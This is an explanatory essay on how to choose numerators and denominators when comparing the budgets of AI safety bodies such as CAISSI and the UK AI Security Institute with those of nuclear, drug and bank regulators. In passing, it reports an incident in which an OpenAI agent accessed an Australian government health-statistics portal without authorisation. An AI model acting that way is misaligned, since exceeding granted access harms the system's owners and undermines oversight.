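# Choosing a denominator when comparing AI regulators with other regulators

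## What a capacity ratio claims

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the small office in the US Commerce Department that tests new AI models, receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the US advanced AI industry has six firms and yearly revenue of $25 billion. On those figures, CAISSI receives four cents for every $100 of industry revenue, or about $1.7 million per firm, enough to pay nine deep-learning engineers at the higher of the two average salaries the paper lists.

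Both results are capacity ratios: a regulator's yearly budget or staff divided by a measure of the industry it oversees (the denominator). Claims that governments underfund AI oversight usually rest on comparing this ratio for AI with the same ratio for a comparison industry, one with an established regulator. Nuclear power, prescription drugs and large banks are natural choices because each has a long-standing regulator that publishes its budget.

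The conclusion people want to draw is often that AI oversight is neglected. Neglectedness is how little society spends on a problem relative to what the problem calls for, taken as a sign that further spending would do much good. EA Forum's *Neglectedness*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has a barer definition (the resources currently allocated to solving the problem) and lists it with importance and tractability as one of three factors for choosing among causes. In one common version the three factors multiply:

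$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}=\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}\times\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ more resources}}\times\frac{\%\text{ more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The last factor, neglectedness, depends only on how much money is already there. Another $10 million would double CAISSI's budget but add 0.15 per cent to that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which the University of Oxford (2024) gives as $6.7 billion. The formula does not include industry revenue, so a low ratio of budget to revenue is evidence of neglectedness only if revenue tracks the resources the problem needs, which requires a separate argument. Oesterheld (2020) makes the related point that counts of people or dollars are easy to measure but matter only as proxies for the good that further effort would do. They work as proxies because, where society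 already invests heavily, someone has usually taken up the best opportunities.

### Parity and adequacy

Two regulators are at parity when they have the same capacity ratio. A regulator is adequately funded when it has enough money and staff to do its job. Neither parity nor adequacy implies the other. Checking for parity takes only arithmetic once the numerator and denominator are chosen, but judging adequacy requires a view of what the job is and what it costs to do.

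Stein and colleagues argue from both parity and adequacy. On parity, they argue that public bodies auditing advanced AI will need staff "roughly on par" with those in other industries of similar market concentration and criticality. Criticality here covers how severe and uncertain the risks are, how sensitive the information is and how costly it is to check a firm's claims. On adequacy, they sent a worksheet to people who audit AI models, asking how many staff an audit of one model would take, and for how long. Eleven people replied, from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits. For each of four of the heavier kinds of evaluation, including expert red-teaming (specialists probing a model for dangerous abilities), the estimates range from 10 to 100 full-time staff for a month, assuming high criticality and looking one to three years ahead. Together, the four would take 40 to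 400 person-months per model, or about 3 to 33 people working for a year. If six firms each brought one such model a year, the work would occupy 20 to 200 people, which is a very loose estimate but one based on the work itself.

Politicians also make adequacy claims, mostly without showing their calculations. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a House hearing in July 2026 at which Jay Obernolte, sponsor of a bill to write CAISI into law, said it would eventually need closer to $100 million a year than the $20 million his bill provides. He had earlier offered an amendment for the larger sum but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the office would need. In Britain, LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman* (2024) reported that the House of Commons science committee had asked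 for support for regulators "commensurate to the scale of the task". Neither claim needs a comparison with another industry, but both lack a costed description of the task.

### Four questions behind one fraction

People quote capacity ratios in answer to at least four different questions, and they rarely say which one they have in mind.

Whether a regulator can get through its work depends on its workload, meaning the amount of supervisory work the industry creates, whatever the industry's revenue. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a US agency that would approve AI models at several stages, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. To help keep the agency's task manageable, only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) would need approval. *Certified Safe* warns that progress may still bring so many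 firms and products over that threshold that the agency lacks the resources to handle all the simultaneous applications. Ten loss-making companies with one model each would send the agency more applications than one very profitable company with a single model.

A capacity ratio is meant to show whether a regulator can match the resources of the firms it oversees. The British committee also made this comparison when it called £10 million for the country's existing regulators "clearly insufficient", particularly beside even the UK revenues of leading AI developers, according to Wired-Gov. A rich firm can hire more lawyers than the regulator, and it can hire the regulator's experts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House hearing that people able to test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. Total industry revenue is a flawed measure here because a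 regulator usually faces firms one at a time. Five firms with $10 billion each have the same total as five thousand with $10 million each, but each of the five has a thousand times the revenue to draw on in a dispute with the regulator.

Expected harm per year is the natural denominator for judging whether public spending is in proportion to the stakes. It is calculated by multiplying the probability of each harmful outcome by its cost and adding up the results. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an Australian opinion piece, argues this way when it calls the country's new institute underfunded because its budget is small for so important a role. It points to cyber security, scams and children's mental health. Revenue can be a badly misleading denominator for this question, since a company that gives a dangerous model away has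 no sales from it.

*Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, from the Australian Academy of Science, proposes a levy of 2.5 per cent on the revenue of AI companies, the largest cloud providers and data centre operators. The levy would fund public computing facilities rather than oversight, but the same rate on Stein and colleagues' $25 billion would raise $625 million a year, more than sixty times CAISSI's budget. This is a good reason to think the industry could pay for more oversight, though it doesn't show that CAISSI could make use of that much money.

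### How a change of denominator reverses a ranking

Suppose two industries, each with its own regulator, and take round numbers invented for the purpose.

| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $200 billion | $10 billion |
| Number of firms | 5 | 1,000 |
| Regulator's yearly budget | $100 million | $50 million |
| Budget per $1,000 of revenue | $0.50 | $5 |
| Budget per firm | $20 million | $50,000 |

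B's regulator is ten times better funded than A's relative to revenue, but A's is four hundred times better funded than B's per firm. Someone could therefore use a correct figure to call either regulator severely underfunded.

It would be natural to suspect that the numbers are rigged, but a reversal like this takes very little contriving. Write $b$ for budget, $R$ for revenue and $F$ for the number of firms. A's regulator looks worse by revenue and better by firms whenever

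$$\frac{F_A}{F_B}<\frac{b_A}{b_B}<\frac{R_A}{R_B}.$$

In the example, the three terms are 0.005, 2 and 20. With B's budget held at $50 million, the two rankings would disagree for any A budget between $250,000 and $1 billion. The range is this wide because revenue per firm is $40 billion in A and $10 million in B. The more an industry's revenue is concentrated in a few companies, the less one can infer from either ratio alone. This matters for AI regulators because the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier developers) are few and large.

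Stein and colleagues count about 1,200 people auditing medical devices at the FDA and about 40 working on the security of nuclear plants, chiefly against cyberattack, at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They divide each figure by industry revenue and scale the result to a $25 billion AI industry. The medical device figure shrinks to between 100 and 200 staff, while the nuclear figure grows to between 1,250 and 2,000. Most of that growth comes from dividing by the size of the US market for cyber security at nuclear plants instead of the much larger sum the plants earn from selling electricity. They put that market at $0.36 billion. (The inputs in their table, 36 staff and $0.36 billion, give 100 staff per billion dollars, not the 66.67 printed there. Using 100 would raise the scaled figure to 2,500.) They call the exercise a first, simplistic estimate and concede in a footnote that the size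 of the AI industry does not necessarily correlate with the demand for audits. That concession is important because the scaling depends on the correlation.

### Comparisons made for AI so far

Some public comparisons have no denominator. When a group of prominent AI researchers called for stronger oversight in May 2024, the University of Oxford's announcement compared the $10 million budget of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) with the FDA's $6.7 billion, which is 670 times as large. But the FDA is responsible for food, drugs and medical devices across the country, and the announcement gives no measure of either agency's task, so the ratio shows only the difference in size, not how well funded each agency is for its work.

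Four months later, Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), from a Washington advocacy group, more carefully compared the announced funding of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and advise on them. The United States came last, behind the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada and Singapore. But the totals covered different numbers of years, and the group acknowledged that on a yearly basis the US figure was "middling at best". The yearly ranking also depended on the group's assumption that the EU's initial budget would last five years, because the EU had not said how long it would last. Converting the totals to yearly figures thus changed the order of the countries, even without dividing by any measure of the industry.

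The group then added that the comparison still made the United States look too good, because the US invests far more in AI than any other country with such an institute. Dividing by private investment lowers the US's relative standing again. That is the right denominator if the point is that a country's spending on safety should keep pace with its spending on development. It is a much weaker guide to workload, because the institutes also examine foreign companies. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from its US counterpart. Dividing the British institute's budget by British investment would leave out much of what it examines.

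David Pocock, an independent senator, made the same kind of comparison in the Australian Senate in June 2026. According to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, he asked why Australia's AI Safety Institute would have so much less than its peers: $29.9 million over four years, against $120 million a year in Britain and $50 million over five years in Canada. Per year, Australia has about a sixteenth of the British sum and three quarters of the Canadian one, so the figures support his complaint much more strongly for Britain than for Canada. Pocock offered no denominator, but one was available for Canada. Its $50 million was about 2% of a $2.4 billion public package for AI, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*

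Tim Ayres, the minister responsible, did not dispute the figures. He replied that the investment was substantial, that the institute would grow, and that it would advise rather than regulate. The last point was the most useful, and it was confirmed in November, when the government announced a separate body with power to fine AI companies, which the institute would supply with technical expertise. Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026) links the decision to an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into a government health-statistics portal without authorisation and the company took about three months to tell the authorities. Anyone repeating Pocock's comparison now would have to decide whether to count one or both bodies in Australia's numerator.

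All of these comparisons treat the other body's funding as a standard, which it may be poorly suited to be. Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISSI's, and ABC News put it at about eight times four months later. Neither multiple is evidence that the British institute has the right amount. Established regulators are no more reliable as benchmarks. Computer Weekly reported that the chair of Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission told a parliamentary committee its budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum for its statutory duties. She said the freeze amounted to a 35 per cent cut. If she is right, an AI regulator funded to match the commission would be underfunded too, even if the denominator tracked workload perfectly. Comparison with an overstaffed regulator would make a sufficient AI budget look too small. Stein and colleagues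 surveyed nine auditing regimes but say they did not measure how effective any of them was.

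## Fixing what is counted before dividing

A government rarely has one figure for what it spends on overseeing AI. Before dividing, an analyst has to choose which body, year and function to count and which currency to use, then find a denominator with the same scope. In the United States, the choice of body alone can change the result more than fivefold.

*FY26 Appropriations*, from Federal Budget IQ, quotes the statement accompanying the spending bill for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to AI research and measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It directed "up to" $10 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST since renamed CAISSI. With the same year, currency and denominator, a ratio that counts funding for all of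 NIST's AI work is 5.5 times as high as one that counts only the centre's.

The true ratio may be higher than 5.5, because the $55 million is a minimum and the $10 million is a maximum. The two lines also don't make clear whether the $10 million is part of the $55 million or additional to it, for a total of $65 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), in a letter to Congress with 25 other organisations, counted it as part of the $55 million. The House Science Committee's hearing charter, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), supports that reading, since it lists $56.0 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026 and includes the centre's proposed growth in that total.

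### Which body

The $10 million is the better numerator for a claim about testing frontier developers' models, because that testing is the centre's job. The other $45 million supports NIST's wider work on AI, which has included a risk management framework used by organisations of all kinds. If the numerator is the full $55 million, the denominator therefore needs to cover a much broader industry, including the businesses that use AI as well as the handful that train the largest models.

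A still wider count could include the Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, which decides what advanced chips American companies may export. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary*, the bureau received $235 million for fiscal 2026, including at least $10 million extra to enforce export licences for semiconductors such as Nvidia's H200. That increase alone is as large as CAISI's entire budget. Adding the whole bureau would raise the American numerator to $245 million, but most of its work is unrelated to AI, and its chip controls affect who can obtain computing power without checking whether American companies' models are safe. The bureau's budget belongs in a count of what the government spends to keep AI from foreign adversaries, but including it in spending on examining frontier models would hide how small the testing budget is.

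A body in the news may have no budget of its own to count. In October 2026 President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. His announcement, reproduced in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), names four leaders, all of whom already run or hold senior posts in other parts of government, and mentions no money. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes the force as a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. For now, the agencies that lend it people probably cover its cost, but it would be absurd to add those agencies' budgets to the numerator.

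A numerator of public resources should leave out people whom AI companies employ or hire to oversee them, even though they may do work that a regulator would otherwise do. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that leading AI companies have promised, under an accord with the White House, to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Anyone who wants to count these people should also count the compliance staff of banks and drug companies. Otherwise, AI will look better supervised only because its private staff were counted and those of other industries were not.

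### Which year, and which stage of the budget

An American budget figure can be a president's request, the maximum in an authorising bill, or an appropriation, and an agency can spend only the appropriation. In 2026 there were at least four figures for CAISSI. It had $10 million, the same as in the previous two fiscal years, according to FedScoop. The administration requested $27 million or $28 million for fiscal 2027, Jay Obernolte's bill specified $20 million a year, and Obernolte hoped for $100 million. Only the $10 million belongs in the numerator of a ratio describing the present.

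The two versions of the request differ because one leaves out adjustments to the existing base. The committee's charter splits a $17.0 million increase into $16.053 million to expand the centre and $0.947 million for those adjustments. Adding only the expansion to a base of about $11 million gives $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), by NIST's own budget officials, adds the full increase to $11.0 million and gets $28.0 million. The $11 million base is also a little above the $10 million that everyone else quotes. That difference is enough to change any ratio by a tenth, but no conclusion about AI oversight should depend on it.

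Congress has not settled the 2027 figure. It had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported that the Energy Department was still working at 2026 funding levels in late November, under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. CAISSI appears to be in the same position. On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still gave its allocation as $10 million a year, so $10 million remains the number to use until an appropriation replaces it.

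Committee drafts can differ greatly from the previous year's enacted budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give the export-control bureau $414.2 million, 76 per cent more than it received for 2026. Comparing that draft figure with CAISI's enacted $10 million would mix two budget years and two stages of the budget process.

Duties can also change without a matching change in funding. The House Science Committee approved an amendment to the bill on the centre that tells the centre to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems do AI research themselves. Besides the $100 million amendment, Obernolte withdrew one that would have let the centre hire enough technical experts for its mission. If the bill passes in that form, the centre will have more work than the authorised sum was designed to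 cover.

Totals for a parent agency can be even less reliable from one year to the next. NIST's budget rose 60 per cent, from $1,157 million in fiscal 2025 to $1,847 million in fiscal 2026, while its research money fell by $13 million. Almost all of the increase came from $663 million for projects that members of Congress had directed to particular outside recipients, as Gates and Szakal explained in an earlier presentation. An analyst using the agency's total would have reported a large expansion of public capacity, even though the laboratories had slightly less to spend.

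### Money or people

Budgets are easier to find than staff numbers, but staff numbers are often a better measure of how much supervision a body can do. The 2027 budget request would fund 34 new positions in NIST's AI work. Because these would be additions to existing staff and Congress has not yet funded them, 34 cannot be used as CAISI's current headcount.

CAISSI's present budget of $10 million puts rough limits on how many people it can employ. The expansion money is about $472,000 for each new position, presumably because it must also pay for computing and contracts. At that rate, the present budget would support about 21 people. The White House science office, which mostly gives advice, has $7.965 million for 33 full-time posts, or about $241,000 each. At that rate, CAISSI could have about 41. If the entire budget went on engineers at the higher average salary in Stein and colleagues'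 paper, it would cover fewer than 60. This range is too wide to calculate a ratio per employee, but it rules out a staff of several hundred on this budget.

A count of full-time posts may also include vacant ones. The Associated Press reports that CAISSI has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months, and that it has stopped publishing its research. On the centre's careers page, which NIST (2026) last updated on 30 September, neither the team that assesses frontier models nor the one that manages partnerships was hiring. A budget measures what an agency may spend, so when posts are unfilled, it will overstate the capacity that companies actually deal with.

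### Which function

The next choice is whether to count testing, advice or enforcement. CAISI's partnerships team manages agreements with AI companies and helps develop voluntary standards. The centre tests models that companies agree to show it and has no power to stop a release. The UK AI Security Institute also depends on companies' cooperation. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine the providers.

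The regulators of the three comparison industries can all compel companies to act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse or suspend a reactor's licence, the FDA can keep a drug off the market, and the Federal Reserve can order a bank to change how it operates. Comparing CAISSI's budget with any of theirs means comparing a testing laboratory with a licensing authority that does its own testing, or reviews other people's, and must also write rules, hear objections and defend its decisions in court. Some of the gap in funding reflects that extra work.

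There are two ways to make the counts comparable. One is to count only the older regulator's technical reviewers and inspectors, as Stein and colleagues tried to do with people who audit medical devices. The other is to keep the older regulator whole and compare it with every AI body that has similar powers. For licensing frontier models in the United States, this second approach gives a numerator of zero, because no federal agency licenses them. That result is informative about the law but doesn't help estimate how well funded an existing regulator is.

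Each comparison industry has its own boundary problem:

- **Nuclear power.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also oversees radioactive materials in hospitals and factories. The right numerator is its spending on reactor safety.
- **Prescription drugs.** The FDA's human drugs programme is a closer match than the whole agency, though it includes medicines sold without prescription and leaves out most vaccines, which belong to a separate programme.
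- **Large banks.** Federal Reserve supervision is divided between the Board in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks, so a figure for the Board alone misses most of the examiners. Even the combined figure is partial, since another agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises the main banks inside most of the biggest groups.

In all three cases, the numerator should be gross spending, including any part the regulator recovers through fees on firms. Subtracting those fees can make a large agency look almost unfunded.

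### Which currency

The Associated Press puts CAISSI's budget at about an eighth of the UK institute's, which implies about $80 million a year for the UK institute. Transformer gives a lower multiple, which implies a little under $60 million, while David Pocock gave a figure of $120 million in the Australian Senate.

At least part of the disagreement may come from different currencies sharing the dollar sign. If Pocock was speaking in Australian dollars, his $120 million would be about 80 million US dollars at an exchange rate of 67 US cents, which matches the Associated Press figure. His $50 million for Canada matches the Canadian-dollar sum in Canada's own announcements. Three national budgets quoted in one sentence with the same symbol can therefore need two conversions before anyone compares them.

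For a single year's ratio, the average market exchange rate over that year is usually good enough. For staff-heavy bodies in countries with very different salaries, headcount is safer, because the same money buys different amounts of engineering time in London, Brussels and San Francisco.

### Matching the denominator

Once the numerator is fixed, the denominator should cover the same territory, period and activity.

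AI comparisons most often fail by mismatching territory. Frontier developers sell worldwide, while each public body answers to one government. Dividing a national budget by worldwide revenue makes every national regulator look weak, especially in small countries. The British science committee avoided this by using developers' UK revenues. Domestic revenue is not always the right denominator, though, because a British tester has much the same work to do on an American model however much of it British customers buy. Anyone using a worldwide denominator should add up the public bodies around the world that examine the industry, after checking that they have the same function.

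The territory to count depends on the industry being compared. American reactors are in the United States, so a national boundary is natural. The FDA decides what drugs Americans may buy, so American drug sales are a natural measure, even though its inspectors also visit factories abroad. The Federal Reserve supervises American banking groups as a whole, including their foreign operations, so their worldwide balance sheets fit better than their domestic ones.

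A simpler mistake is to divide the total from a multi-year announcement, such as Canada's or Australia's, by one year's revenue. Even when both figures are annual, their dates matter if the industry is growing quickly. If revenue doubles every year, measuring it six months later raises the denominator by 41 per cent and cuts the ratio by 29 per cent, even though nothing has changed at the regulator.

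Several mismatches can occur at once. Suppose the numerator contains $T$ years of money, of which a share $\varphi$ pays for the function in question, and the denominator is worldwide although only a share $s$ of it lies within the regulator's territory. Then

$$\text{calculated ratio}=\text{matched ratio}\times\frac{T\,s}{\varphi}.$$

Suppose the correct ratio is a regulator's annual testing budget divided by the industry's annual domestic revenue. Using a five-year budget, all of it for testing, and annual worldwide revenue instead gives twice the correct answer if 40 per cent of that revenue is domestic. If only 20 per cent is domestic, the two errors cancel and the answer is right. A plausible ratio is therefore weak evidence that someone matched the boundaries properly, and each boundary is worth checking separately.

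### The numerators

The table gives the annual amounts to divide, in US dollars. An empty cell does not mean zero. The three American comparison regulators publish budgets, so their empty cells still need to be filled from those budgets, using the boundary in the second column.

| Body | What to count | Yearly budget | Staff | Power over firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Frontier model testing and guidelines, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | | None; tests by agreement |
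| NIST's AI work (US) | AI research and measurement, including CAISSI, fiscal 2026 | At least $55 million | | None; voluntary standards |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Whole institute, 2026 | About $80 million, inferred from CAISSI's share | | None; tests by agreement |
| AI Office (EU) | Supervision of general-purpose models | | | Can demand documents, evaluate models and fine |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (US) | Reactor licensing and inspection | | | Licenses reactors |
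| FDA human drugs programme (US) | Drug review and inspection | | | Approves drugs |
| Federal Reserve supervision (US) | Board and Reserve Bank examiners for large banks | | | Can issue binding orders |

The EU row has no budget because calculating a yearly figure from the initial sum would require guessing $T$. The drugs row omits the FDA's $6.7 billion because that figure covers the whole agency. It can serve as an upper limit on drug oversight, but a ratio calculated from it will make that oversight look better funded than it is, by an unknown amount. The staff column is empty because the available counts, such as the 36 nuclear cyber specialists reported by Stein and colleagues, each cover a different function from the one in the row.

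## Dividing by industry revenue

Revenue is a reasonable denominator to start with. Listed companies have to publish it, and it gives some idea of what a firm can spend on staff and lawyers when it disagrees with its regulator. Dividing by revenue also gives the levy rate that would fund the regulator. If a regulator's budget is $1 for every $1,000 of industry revenue, a levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would cover it.

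Published accounts are very new in AI. Anthropic became the first publicly traded frontier developer on 19 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and had to file its accounts beforehand. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion. OpenAI is still private, and its revenue figure of $10 billion for the same quarter comes from an unnamed source in both The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

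Revenue is a poor guide to what a young company can spend, because investors may be paying most of its bills. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $8.1 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash*. It spent about $12.6 billion, including $1.5 billion on one legal settlement, which was 2.8 times its revenue. In the first half of 2026 its operating costs were only 4 per cent above its revenue, but it also held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, which revenue does not include.

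Dividing by revenue works better for calculating a levy. Anthropic took in the equivalent of CAISSI's whole $10 million in less than an hour and a half of the third quarter, so a levy to cover it would be trivial. But the 2.5 per cent levy that the Australian Academy of Science proposed would have cost Anthropic $424 million that quarter. The company had just returned to an operating loss, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Because a tax on revenue applies whether or not a company makes a profit, the levy would have raised that loss from $567 million to $991 million.

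### The ratio in four industries

CAISSI's $10 million is for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, so the revenue should cover the same twelve months. Anthropic's revised filing reports about 5,300 employees and a little over $6.6 million of revenue per employee for that period, or about $35 billion in total. OpenAI's revenue has to be estimated. Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported* puts it at $6.7 billion in the second quarter. In the third quarter it was $10 billion, nearly three times the figure a year earlier. If quarterly revenue never fell during that year, OpenAI's total for the twelve months was between $23 billion and $30 billion. The two companies' combined revenue was then about $60 billion.

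The table uses round mid-2020s figures for the comparison industries, meant to show orders of magnitude. Anyone quoting the results should first replace these figures with the regulators' published budgets. Bank revenue is counted after subtracting the interest banks pay.

| Industry and body counted | Yearly budget | Yearly revenue | Budget per $1,000 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power: Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reactor work | $0.5 billion | $35 billion | $14 |
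| Prescription drugs: FDA human drugs programme | $2.5 billion | $500 billion | $5 |
| Large banks: Federal Reserve supervision | $1 billion | $1,000 billion | $1 |
| AI: CAISSI alone | $10 million | $60 billion | $0.17 |
| AI: CAISSI and the UK AI Security Institute | $90 million | $60 billion | $1.50 |

CAISSI on its own has by far the lowest ratio of budget to industry revenue. The order of nuclear power, drugs, banks and CAISSI would stay the same even if any one input were off by a factor of two. CAISSI would need about $60 million a year to match the ratio for banks, $300 million for drugs and around $850 million for nuclear power. The highest of these figures is fourteen times the lowest, so "parity with established regulators" does not specify a single budget.

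The last row adds the British institute's budget, because the $60 billion is worldwide revenue and the institute tests the same companies' models under the same kind of agreement. This multiplies the ratio by nine and puts AI slightly ahead of large banks. The inputs are too rough to establish that small lead, but AI no longer trails banks by a clear margin. It remains far behind drugs and nuclear power, partly because regulators in those industries do licensing work that neither AI body does.

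Bank revenue is also an awkward denominator. When interest rates are high, it is much larger if it includes all the interest banks receive, without subtracting what they pay to depositors and lenders. The Federal Reserve sets short-term rates, so its monetary policy can change its own capacity ratio as a bank supervisor.

### Growth without any change in the regulator

The office now called CAISI has had $10 million a year for the past three fiscal years. Over those years, OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled to a full year) rose from $2 billion to nearly $50 billion.

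| Date | OpenAI run rate | $10 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | 0.5% |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.17% |
| Start of 2026 | $20 billion | 0.05% |
| August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Under 0.025% |
| End of September 2026 | Nearly $50 billion | 0.02% |
| End of September 2026, counting partner sales as Anthropic does | Nearly $70 billion | 0.014% |

The share fell by a factor of 25, or 35 if one uses the last row, while the budget stayed the same. Keeping the share at its 2023 level of 0.5 per cent would now require a budget of $250 million. But that 0.5 per cent came from dividing a new office's first budget by the sales of a company that had only recently begun to sell much, and nobody chose it as a standard.

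The fall shows that OpenAI's resources have grown faster than the office's, but not that the office's work has grown 25-fold. If a company sells the same model to ten times as many customers, it has ten times the revenue, but a laboratory testing that model for dangerous abilities has about the same tests to run. New models, abilities and uses add work, but not in fixed proportion to sales.

Dividing by revenue also makes an industry with very low sales look heavily regulated. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024. CAISSI's $10 million would have been 24 per cent of revenue in 2023 and 2.6 per cent in 2024, compared with 0.22 per cent in 2025 and 0.03 per cent in the year to September 2026. On the 2023 figure, Anthropic looks about seventeen times as heavily overseen as the nuclear industry. The ratio is undefined for a company with no revenue, even though such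 a company can still train a dangerous model. Drug regulation has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the FDA reviews trials by companies that have never sold a medicine. Those companies have little effect on the total in a large, mature industry, but companies with little or no revenue were a large part of the AI industry in 2023.

### Which revenue figure

On 29 September, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) repeated a report from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly $70 billion. Nine days later, the reported figure was $20 billion lower. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that the higher number was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales on Anthropic's basis. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic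 records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

For a capacity ratio, either method works if applied to every company. Mixing them, as the $60 billion above unavoidably does, understates OpenAI relative to Anthropic. The corrected figure is also uncertain. Reuters says it could not verify the figure in its report *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*, carried by The Straits Times. The last two decimal places of any such share are therefore not meaningful.

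A run rate is also a different quantity from booked revenue, the sum a company actually records over a year. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* makes the distinction, and for fast-growing companies it matters a great deal. Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was $9 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, yet it booked $4.6 billion that year. If revenue grows smoothly by a factor $g$ over a year, then

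$$\frac{\text{run rate at year end}}{\text{revenue booked that year}}=\frac{g\ln g}{g-1}.$$

When a company doubles in size over a year, its run rate at the end of the year is 1.4 times the revenue it booked that year. For a company that grows tenfold, the multiple is 2.6. Anthropic's was just under 2. For an electricity company growing by 2 per cent a year it is 1.01, so using a run rate for AI and booked revenue for nuclear power biases the comparison against the AI regulator. In the table of four industries, multiplying third-quarter revenue by four would have given AI revenue of $108 billion instead of $60 billion and cut CAISSI's ratio from $0.17 to $0.09. Booked revenue is better for comparing AI with established industries. A run rate is useful for estimating what a levy would raise if sales held steady.

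Neither figure includes AI sales inside larger companies. Google and Meta train frontier models but earn most of their money from advertising, and a better model may raise their revenue only by increasing ad sales. Leaving them out makes the denominator too small. Including all their revenue would add hundreds of billions of dollars and make the ratio mostly reflect the size of the advertising market. Splitting their revenue requires an assumption about how much of it comes from AI, and the ratio's accuracy would depend on that assumption.

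Adding cloud providers' revenue to the denominator counts some money twice. When a customer buys Anthropic's model through Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, and Amazon may count its cut as revenue too. Anthropic also spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, much of which became its suppliers' revenue. An analyst who wants the whole supply chain in the denominator should subtract what the companies pay one another.

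### How scholars of securities regulation used these ratios

Researchers have used capacity ratios most thoroughly in securities regulation, where agencies such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission police share trading and company disclosure. In *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, Jackson and Roe (2009) examined whether countries with better-resourced regulators have larger stock markets. Earlier research, including work by La Porta and colleagues, had scored regulators on their legal powers and found little connection between those powers and market size. Jackson and Roe argued that a regulator may lack the resources to use its powers, so they measured staff per million people and budget per billion dollars of GDP instead.

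The two kinds of measure can give very different results. France scored well above average on legal powers, but its regulator had $28,900 per billion dollars of GDP, about a third of the mean. Canada and Spain had economies of similar size, but Canada had nearly 39 securities regulators per million people and Spain had just over eight.

Jackson and Roe met the same boundary problems as anyone counting AI regulators. Some countries have one agency for banks, insurers and securities, so they built three samples:

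- **Basic:** countries that reported securities resources separately, with staff figures for 30 countries and budgets for 26.
- **Extended:** the basic sample plus countries whose own reports allowed them to divide a combined agency, for 38 and 34.
- **Extrapolated:** the extended sample plus countries where they estimated the split from the median elsewhere, for 53 and 46.

They relied mainly on the extended sample and repeated the main tests on the other samples. An analyst studying a regulator with several jobs could similarly report the ratio with and without the estimated splits and check whether the conclusion changes.

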